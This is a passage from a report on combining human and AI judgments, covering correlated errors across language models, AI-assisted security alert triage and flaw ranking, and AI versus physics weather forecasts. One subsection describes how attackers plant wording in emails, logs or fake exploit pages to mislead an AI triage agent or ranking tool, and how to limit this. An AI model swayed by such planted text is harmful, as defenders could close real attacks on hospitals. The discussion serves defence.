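| 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.111 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.116 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 0.118 |

When the correlation between the human and AI errors reaches 0.87, adding the AI's estimate no longer improves the combined one. This limit is the square root of the better (lower) Brier score divided by the square root of the worse one, so it falls as the gap in accuracy grows. If one source scores 0.04 and the other 0.16, the limit is 0.5. People who are far less accurate than a machine therefore need to make quite different mistakes from it for their estimates to be worth including.

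Shared mistakes also weaken the confirmation tree, because a case closes as soon as the first person and the machine agree. Berger and colleagues measure shared judgment with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If kappa is 0.5 both between people and between people and the machine, then by their formulas the accuracy of the tree in the earlier example falls from 80.5% to about 73%, below the machine's 75%. The share of cases that close with the first person and the machine both wrong rises from 7.5% to 17.5%.

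### Different models, similar mistakes

An agency might try to avoid this problem by asking several AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. These were older models without search. The correlation also overstates how similar their reasoning was, because all forecasters' errors on a question depend partly on the same unpredictable outcome. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake.

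Newer models are not clearly more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent sources:

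effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. Judging answers is a different task from forecasting, so the correlation may differ for the ministry's outage forecasts.

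Copies of a single model are even worse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated betting market in which ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

Multiple-choice tests show shared mistakes more directly because each question has several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

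*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

These percentages are good evidence that models share errors, but they depend on the test, so an agency needs to measure the correlation on its own questions. Models may fail together because a question is hard for everyone or because they share a particular flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that researchers cannot separate these explanations well if they compare only similar models.

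A team can also choose models whose forecasts differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best combination of five forecasts drawn from five models. On 113 questions, the best combination used four of the models. Dropping Grok 4 from it reduced accuracy the most, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that dropping either one barely reduced accuracy. The researchers chose the combination and scored it on the same questions, so the reported gains are probably too high.

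Peng and colleagues fitted their weights on separate data. In 11 of 16 groups of models, they found a pair of weaker models that together matched or beat the strongest one. The groups contained about 70 pairs of weaker models on average, so some of these results may be due to chance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors will differ. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models more directly, by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers together instead of separately. This indicates how much structure the answers share.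 The pairs with the least shared structure had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the pairs with the most. An agency could use such a measure to narrow its choice of models before it has any outcomes of its own.

### When everyone relies on the same few models

Separate organizations can also share errors. If the ministry, its insurer and the hospitals' software supplier all consult similar models, they may all dismiss the same risk, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

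Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is due to error. But if the models fail to detect a hospital's weakness, every organization that might have inspected the hospital could pass it over.

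People could also spread the models' errors by adopting them. Spiro tested for this effect in 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what the models predicted, but mostly because both were moving toward the truth. The remaining effect was small and could have been due to chance. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it covered an early period and unusually skilled forecasters. Analysts who now consult a model every day may be influenced more.

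### Combining the estimates in practice

The ministry should collect separate first estimates. Each analyst records a probability and the main reasons for it before seeing the AI's number, and the AI forecasts without seeing the analysts' numbers or a market price. Before recording their estimates, analysts can ask the AI for documents and facts. The ministry should keep the first estimates even if people change their minds, because without them it cannot calculate how much either source adds.

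The ministry should then set the weights in advance and record them with the model version they apply to. Tiwari and colleagues left the outside forecast unchanged until they had 150 outcomes, a reasonable starting point if the analysts have the better record. After that, the ministry can use different weights for different kinds of question without relying too much on a few cases. In the study's method, a kind of question with n past outcomes gets n / (n + 50) of its weight from its own history and the rest from the history of all questions. Suppose the best weight on the AI is 0.20 over all questions but 0.50 for pharmacy systems, which have 25 past outcomes. The ministry would use one-third of 0.50 and two-thirds of 0.20, or 0.30. It should check the result on later questions.

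Finally, a team needs a rule for large disagreements. If the analysts put the chance of an outage at 1% and the AI puts it at 10%, a weight of 0.2 on the AI gives 2.8%. But one side may know something decisive, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and then a weight based on ordinary questions is a poor guide.

The ministry could set the threshold as a ratio of odds, because a gap of nine percentage points matters far more near zero than near 50%. The odds for 1% and 10% differ by a factor of 11, while the odds for 41% and 50% differ by a factor of only 1.4. Whenever the factor is above three, for example, a second analyst who has seen neither estimate would make a separate one. The analysts would then compare the evidence behind all three estimates, check any fact that explains the gap, and record the final probability and the reason for it. This procedure extends the confirmation tree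 from yes-or-no answers to probabilities, and the ministry would have to test whether it improves the forecasts. The ministry should also send a second analyst a random sample of the cases where people and the AI agree, because checking only disagreements would miss shared mistakes.

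## Cyber threats: sorting alerts and software flaws

The ministry's security staff need more than a forecast of next year's outages to decide what to work on each morning. They have a queue of alerts, which are automatic warnings of possible attacks on a hospital's network, and a queue of flaws in the hospitals' software that attackers could use to break in. Both queues are longer than people can get through, and most of the items in them will never harm anyone. But the volume also lets analysts check a tool's record within weeks, which they can't do for nationwide outages.

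### What the two teams do

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a security operations center at a large university handles alerts. When a computer contacts a suspicious internet address, analysts look up the address in services that track known attackers. They then search the logs, identify the device that made the contact, find its owner, and decide whether there was an intrusion. The decision takes a small part of their time, and they spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

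*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes AI software that filters alerts, ranks them, and groups those that probably belong to the same attack. Language models can then summarize the evidence, explain an unfamiliar command, or draft a report or response.

A vulnerability team tries to fix software flaws before attackers use them. Each publicly recorded flaw gets an identifier called a CVE. The team checks whether its hospitals run the affected software, decides how urgent the flaw is, then tests and installs the supplier's fix, called a patch. Few organizations keep up. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

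People should usually decide whether to close a serious alert, disconnect a machine, or postpone a patch, because someone has to answer for these decisions and they depend on local facts. Disconnecting an infected computer may stop an attack but also shut down a fetal monitor, and a security update can take hospitals offline, as the CrowdStrike update did. Automation makes more sense for actions that are urgent and easy to reverse, such as blocking one outside address for an hour.

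### More flaws than people can fix

Organizations recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which attributes the discovery of most of these flaws to AI-assisted searching. The share that attackers exploit has stayed stable at about 1.4%. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalog of exploited flaws in 2026.

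The 1.4% is only a rough base rate. The website Zero Day Clock publishes both counts but deliberately does not divide one by the other. One reason is that more organizations can now issue identifiers, which raises the number of recorded flaws even if attackers behave no differently. A flaw added to the catalog this year may also be years old, and attackers may later exploit one published last week.

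In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in exploited flaws in the US government's catalog. VulnCheck's larger catalog has since grown faster, gaining nearly 500 entries in the first half of the year and more than 850 in the next four and a half months. The second figure was calculated by subtraction, and some of those entries may record older attacks.

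Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), exploitation began on or before the day of publication for about 23% of newly cataloged flaws, so ranking published flaws cannot prevent those first attacks.

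Fixes for software flaws lag far behind their discovery. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations an AI model that finds flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by November 2. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them. VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger counted 217 as fixed, 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers but not yet fixed, and 2,073 as duplicates or withdrawn. Anthropic said in October that it did not have enough people to validate the model's findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the project's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

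The count of 217 understates what the project has fixed because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026).

### Why most warnings are false

Suppose attackers will exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. A tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers then check every flag and dismiss 10% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones.

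| | Exploited | Not exploited | Share of the list that is exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 1,400 | 98,600 | 1.4% |
| Flagged by the tool | 1,260 | 4,930 | 20% |
| Kept by the reviewers | 1,134 | 493 | 70% |

The tool flags 90% of exploited flaws and only 5% of harmless ones, but there are so many more harmless flaws that only one flag in five is right. The reviewers greatly reduce the share of false flags, but they also lower the share of exploited flaws caught from 90% to 81%. In all, the team misses 266 exploited flaws, 140 because the tool did not flag them and 126 because the reviewers dismissed them.

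Raising the tool's catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 20% to 22%. Cutting its false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would increase that share to 56%. The ministry should therefore ask a supplier for both rates and calculate the share of correct flags at its own base rate. If only one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, about one in 56 flags from a tool with the original rates will be correct.

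### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Many organizations rank flaws by severity on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A severity score measures how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new EPSS scores every day.

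Jacobs and colleagues describe how they built the third version:

1. They collected 6.4 million daily records of attempted exploitation from networks of sensors, covering 12,243 flaws over six and a half years. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw.
2. They described each flaw by 1,477 features, such as its age, its supplier, words in its description, and whether anyone had published code for exploiting it.
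3. They trained a series of decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones.
4. They trained the final model on data up to October 31, 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on December 1, and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days. Testing on a later period matters because a random split would have let the model learn from the future.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a team would fix, and efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that attackers tried to exploit. Fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more gave 82% coverage but meant fixing 58% of all flaws. Choosing flaws by their EPSS scores gave the same coverage with 7% of flaws fixed. EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, where lower is better. Sensors detected exploitation attempts on about 4% of flaws that month, so forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about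 0.04.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, later got much less favorable results when they tested the fourth version on flaws that had been public for only 30 days. They excluded flaws already in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws, used EPSS and CVSS to select 5% of the rest each, and checked which flaws entered the catalog over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later entered the catalog | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both |
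|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 of 38,368 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 of 15,141 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the severity list went to flaws tied at a score of 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of the list. Even with the luckiest tie-breaking, the list would have caught nine, compared with 16 for EPSS. In early 2026, either system could have come out ahead, depending on how ties were broken.

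The results of the two tests differ so much mainly because the tasks were different. Jacobs and colleagues included old flaws that attackers had been trying to exploit for years, which are easier to predict, and counted any attempt. Martinuz and Ceravolo asked which new flaws would enter a short official list. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 entries in that list and 4,599 in VulnCheck's catalog, so attackers probably exploited some of the flaws that the test counted as false alarms. Still, a team deciding which of this month's new flaws to fix should expect results closer to the second test, in which fewer than 1% of the flaws EPSS chose entered the official list.

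Such models also lose accuracy over time. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, by one of the system's builders, says the third version had become slightly less accurate over two years. The fifth version replaced the fourth on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports the builders' own figures, which give the fifth version a score of 0.633 and the fourth 0.514 on the same data. Random ranking would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking would score 1.

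*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS does not account for an organization's own defenses or for the damage an attack would do, and the ministry needs to know both. The same flaw matters more on a medication system than on a cafeteria menu. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a decision tree that also covers whether attackers can reach the system and how its failure would affect safety and essential services. People have to make those judgments, and teams could interpret the questions in an early version differently. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines, and organizations now have to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines exposed to the internet.

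### Trials of AI assistants

Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university's security center, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI agent that reads an alert, runs the usual searches and drafts a report in the format the analysts already used. Experienced analysts could use it on real alerts during the last four months and rewrite its instructions to suit their habits.

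Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports more than 90% of the time. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per alert. Banstola and colleagues think the most important factor was that analysts could easily check the output, because the agent presented its evidence just as an analyst would have.

The study had no control group, and the savings depend on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work used to take. People who found the agent helpful were also more likely to become heavy users. More importantly, reuse doesn't measure accuracy, since copying a wrong conclusion counts the same as copying a right one.

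Other studies give a mixed picture:

- Kramer and colleagues, whose work Banstola and colleagues summarize, tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the AI, the summaries could take less effort and be more readable and consistent.
- A ten-month study followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The alert-screening survey reports that 31% of the queries concerned the meaning of commands and 22% concerned writing or editing. Only some of the analysts kept using it.
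- *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a tool that explained its AI's output to analysts in a working center. They used it little, and it did not make them more accurate.

The results for summaries fit a broader pattern: human-AI teams do better at creating something than at choosing between options. Sorting alerts involves choosing, so a tool that improves reports may not improve verdicts. Several companies sell AI assistants for this work, but Banstola and colleagues found little documentation of how they operate beyond marketing materials. Banstola and colleagues were also evaluating an agent they had built, so they had an interest in the result. The ministry should run its own trial and measure both attacks caught and time saved.

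### Language models give lower risk ratings

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five language models with 50 people. Both groups were given the same 18 answers from a fictional company about its security, such as how it managed user accounts, logs and backups, and rated the risk of each from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60. Ratings from senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87.

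The human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.81, so the models could help rank concerns. Fixed thresholds are riskier. If the ministry sent every answer with an average rating above 2.5 to a specialist, it would send all 18 using the human ratings but only four using the models' ratings.

The study by Pinto and colleagues cannot show that the models underestimate risk, as they conclude, because the company was imaginary and there was no real outcome to check the ratings against. Only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security, and individuals disagreed widely. The models' average ratings also varied, from 1.50 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 2.92 for ChatGPT 5, and ChatGPT 5's ratings were not significantly different from those of the less senior people. The simulated experts who estimated cyber losses also gave lower figures than human specialists, but again there was no known answer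 to compare them with. The ministry can use a model's ratings to order a queue, but should set any cutoff by checking what happened to cases on both sides of it.

### Attackers write some of the evidence

Unlike storms, attackers can deliberately mislead analysts. They choose the wording of a fraudulent email, the names of their files and some of what a break-in leaves in the logs. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so wording in the evidence can influence its conclusion. An attacker may use that wording to make an attack look like routine maintenance, or to set off so many alarms elsewhere that analysts overlook the real one.

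Flaw rankings have a similar weakness because they rely partly on public web pages. Published exploit code was the most influential group of features in the third version of EPSS, and anyone can publish a page and claim it contains exploit code. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes reviewing such pages for VulnCheck. Many contained no exploit code, and fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws. Such pages could mislead a ranking tool even if nobody intended it.

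Attackers could also switch to flaws with low scores, since defenders leave those until last. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers were doing this or manipulating the model's inputs. They thought using many separate sources would limit the effect of any false ones.

Past accuracy is a weak guarantee in cybersecurity because attackers can adapt. Suppose a tool caught 90% of last year's attacks, but most of the attackers weren't trying to evade it. Someone who finds a method it missed can use that method every time, against all 400 hospitals, and the tool will catch almost none of those attacks.

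The ministry can limit the damage by restricting what its AI can do. The university's agent could read records but not change them, so misleading it could not alter the center's systems. A misled agent could still persuade an analyst to close the alert for a real attack. Analysts should therefore check important conclusions with a source the attacker is unlikely to control, for example by phoning the ward. Their attempts to break the system before relying on it should include misleading emails and log entries.

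### Signs of failure

A growing queue is the easiest sign to see. If 500 alerts arrive each day and analysts close 480, the queue will grow by 600 in 30 days. The ministry should track the age of the oldest high-priority alerts as well as the total, because a team can keep the total steady by closing easy cases and leaving the hard ones. It should also count the software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and that remain unpatched on machines exposed to the internet.

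A shrinking queue can be a bad sign too, if analysts are closing alerts unread. Possible signs of this are dozens of alerts closed in the same minute, or reports that match the AI's draft word for word although nobody opened the evidence. Neither proves carelessness, since some alerts are identical. A better check is to insert a few harmless test attacks each week, some with a wrong AI summary, and count how many the analysts catch.

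The most serious sign is an incident that someone discovers outside the alert system, such as when a patient's records turn up for sale. The ministry should trace each of these incidents through its logs. Perhaps no sensor detected the attack, the filter discarded the alert, an analyst closed it, or the patch was still waiting for approval. Each cause needs a different fix, and more training for analysts won't help if the filter discarded the alert before they saw it. The ministry has to keep discarded alerts long enough to do this, because an intrusion may be discovered months after the first warning.

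## Climate and extreme weather: forecasting hazards and judging long-term risk

Storms don't adapt to forecasting models the way attackers adapt to security tools, so a weather model's record is a better guide to how well it will perform next week than a security tool's record is. Forecasters also add to that record several times a day. The US National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025, and within five days it could compare each one with what the storm had done.

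Forecasts for longer periods have far fewer outcomes to score. Colorado State University forecasts the whole Atlantic hurricane season, so it gets one result a year. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that the university's April outlook put the season's activity at 73% of average, using a measure that combines the strength and duration of storms. The university had cut its forecast to 41% by July, and the actual figure was 16%. A single result is weak evidence about the method, even when the miss is this large.

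A health ministry needs weather forecasts to decide whether to evacuate a coastal hospital this week, and estimates of climate risk to decide whether to rebuild it on higher ground. It can check the weather forecasts against outcomes within days. It can't check a climate forecast for 2060 for decades, so it has to judge climate estimates mostly by the methods used to produce them.

### Learned models, physics models and forecasters

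A physics-based weather model starts with an estimate of the current temperature, pressure and wind around the globe. It then calculates how those values will change by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere, which requires a supercomputer. A learned model starts with the same kind of estimate but uses what it learned from decades of past weather data to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. It repeats this step, using its own output as the new starting point, until it has a forecast for the next week or two. Once trained, it can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

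Learned models still depend on physics models. Their training data usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Most also get their starting conditions from a physics-based system.

Both kinds can run as an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model. If a hurricane passes over the hospital in 15 of 50 runs, the estimated probability of that happening is 30%.

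In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes how National Hurricane Center forecasters use these models. They test a new model before relying on it, learn where it does well, and compare it with others that make different kinds of errors. They also decide when to warn the public, usually about 36 hours before they expect dangerous winds or a storm surge. A hospital manager can't tell from a storm track alone whether the access road will flood, so someone who knows the coast has to work that out.

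Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, which complicates evacuations, so forecasters adjust the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this.

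### The hurricane record

The center scores its own forecasts and the models' forecasts on the same storms. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the results for 2025. Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions. These are the average errors in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.15 miles):

| Track forecast | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
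|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official human forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| European physics model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US hurricane physics model | 107.1 | 180.2 | 85.4 | 163.1 |
| Weighted mix of models | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Simple baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behavior and the history of past storms. The center uses it to calculate skill:

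skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Three days ahead in the Atlantic, DeepMind's forecast had a skill of 77% and the official forecast had 72%, and DeepMind's error was 18% smaller. DeepMind's error was also 22% smaller five days ahead in the Pacific, but the official forecast was slightly better five days ahead in the Atlantic.

DeepMind had no such lead on intensity, which is the storm's maximum sustained wind. These are the average errors in knots:

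| Intensity forecast | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official human forecast | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 14.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| European physics model | 29.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| US hurricane physics model | 16.2 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Weighted mix of models | 17.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
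| Simple baseline | 31.0 | 37.3 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

Forecasters matched DeepMind's model three days ahead in the Atlantic and did better in the Pacific. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts also caught more cases of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, than the models the center compared them with. But DeepMind's model was available only in the 2025 season.

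DeepMind's lead on storm tracks seems to have grown in 2026. Lowry reports preliminary figures up to September 6 that show DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones, and its intensity forecasts were about as good. Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

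Average errors may not show how steady a forecast was or how soon it was right. DeepMind had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on the right direction. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had been steadier and had found the right track sooner.

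### What the record shows about the team

The official forecast has been the work of a human-AI team since 2025, when the center's forecasters began consulting AI models in their daily operations. The team's track forecasts were mostly worse than those of DeepMind's model alone, so the team did not achieve synergy on tracks. Hogsett's claim that the official forecast is more skillful than any individual model holds for 2023 to 2025 as a whole, in a comparison that excludes DeepMind's model, but not for most track forecasts in 2025.

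In 2025, the track errors of official forecasts for Atlantic storms were 5% to 14% below their average for the previous five years. AI may have helped, but the storms were different and the physics models may have improved too. Nobody made official forecasts without AI for comparison, so there is no way to tell from the record whether it improved the forecasters' work.

The tables also contain fewer independent results than they appear to. The five-day Atlantic averages come from 59 forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm, so a single unusual storm can change the ranking.

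The center could find out what forecasters add by having some of them record a track before they see DeepMind's, and by comparing the official forecast with an automatic mix of forecasts that includes DeepMind's. If the mix were as accurate and steady as the official forecast, forecasters could spend less time on the track and more on warnings.

The ministry can already use the center's record to judge how much room for error to allow. The center draws a cone around each forecast track, using circles sized so that two-thirds of its errors over the past five years would fall inside them. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles. The storm's center should end up outside that circle about a third of the time, and dangerous winds can reach well beyond it, so a hospital just outside the cone may still need to evacuate.

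### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Season averages say little about storms unlike any the model has seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this directly. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but has never been observed. The researchers created one artificially by hiding strong storms from a learned model called FourCastNet. They trained it on five versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

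- all the data
- no strong storms, leaving out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5
- the same amount of data removed at random, but with every strong storm kept
- no strong storms in the North Atlantic
- no strong storms in the western Pacific

They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and in this dataset the pressure in a Category 5 storm falls below 970 hPa.

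The models trained without strong tropical storms could not forecast them. Their predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started these models from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. Models with random data removed did about as well as those trained on all of it, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of Category 5 storms, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem. The forecasts did not reveal it either, because they showed a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

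The models whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better there, apparently because they had learned from storms in the other. But training on equally low pressures outside the tropics did not help, probably because those storms form differently. So a model may be able to forecast an event that is new to one place if its training data include something physically similar elsewhere.

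### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported a similar weakness on a much larger scale in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined a record as a value beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count the same large event at many places and times.

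Three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat the leading European physics model on ordinary weather, but the physics model was better almost every time on record-breaking weather. The learned models predicted too few records, and the further a value went past the old record, the more they underestimated it. They also tended to make errors on the same events. Zhang and colleagues advised against relying on the learned models alone for early warnings.

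Papers published in October challenged how far this conclusion applies. The three learned models each gave a single forecast, and their training rewarded them for predicting roughly the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 36°C and a 20% chance of reaching 42°C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 37.2°C, which is below the record and 4.8°C too low if the record is broken. A single run of a perfect physics model would show 42°C about one time in five. The physics model would therefore look much better when judged only on record-breaking days, even if both models had the same information.

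A fairer test is to ask each system for the probability of a record and to include the days when none occurs. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% better than the European physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with between 9% and 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than WeatherNext 2's.

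Wessel and colleagues also used records from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was probably trained on weather up to 2021, so some of the "records" may not have exceeded everything in its training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, avoided this problem by counting only values beyond anything seen up to 2021. The four learned ensembles they tested still did better than the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every range. For heat, their advantage grew as the margin over the old record increased. For wind, it shrank with larger margins and longer lead times.

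These results go against the expectations of two of the April paper's researchers, who told Physics World (2026) that they suspected ensembles would have similar trouble with unprecedented weather. Even the older models may have been more useful than they looked. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted every model's forecasts in the same way and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative about extremes than the physics model in most settings.

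AI models still have trouble predicting strong winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the system behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately. A hospital needs to know the wind speed as well as the track to judge whether its roof will hold.

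The October papers do not overturn the experiment by Sun and colleagues. A heat record in one town may be an ordinary summer day in another, so a model could have learned about such heat from other places, just as FourCastNet learned from storms in another ocean. A storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979 is a harder test. The most direct way to settle the matter would be to repeat the experiment with a modern ensemble model trained without strong storms.

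The score used also affects how models rank. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that learned models generally do better when a score penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses, while physics models typically do better when the score counts only events that happened. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that checking forecasts against a different reconstruction of past weather can also reverse a ranking. The ministry should decide how many unnecessary evacuations it would accept to avoid one missed disaster, then compare models on that basis. It should also keep using physics models for extreme winds.

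### Mapping the evidence on climate risk

A long-term assessment usually starts with the research on how climate change affects people, but there is too much of it to read. In machine-assisted evidence mapping, people label a sample of studies, a model learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and people check the results. The finished map might show how many studies link heat to hospital admissions in each region.

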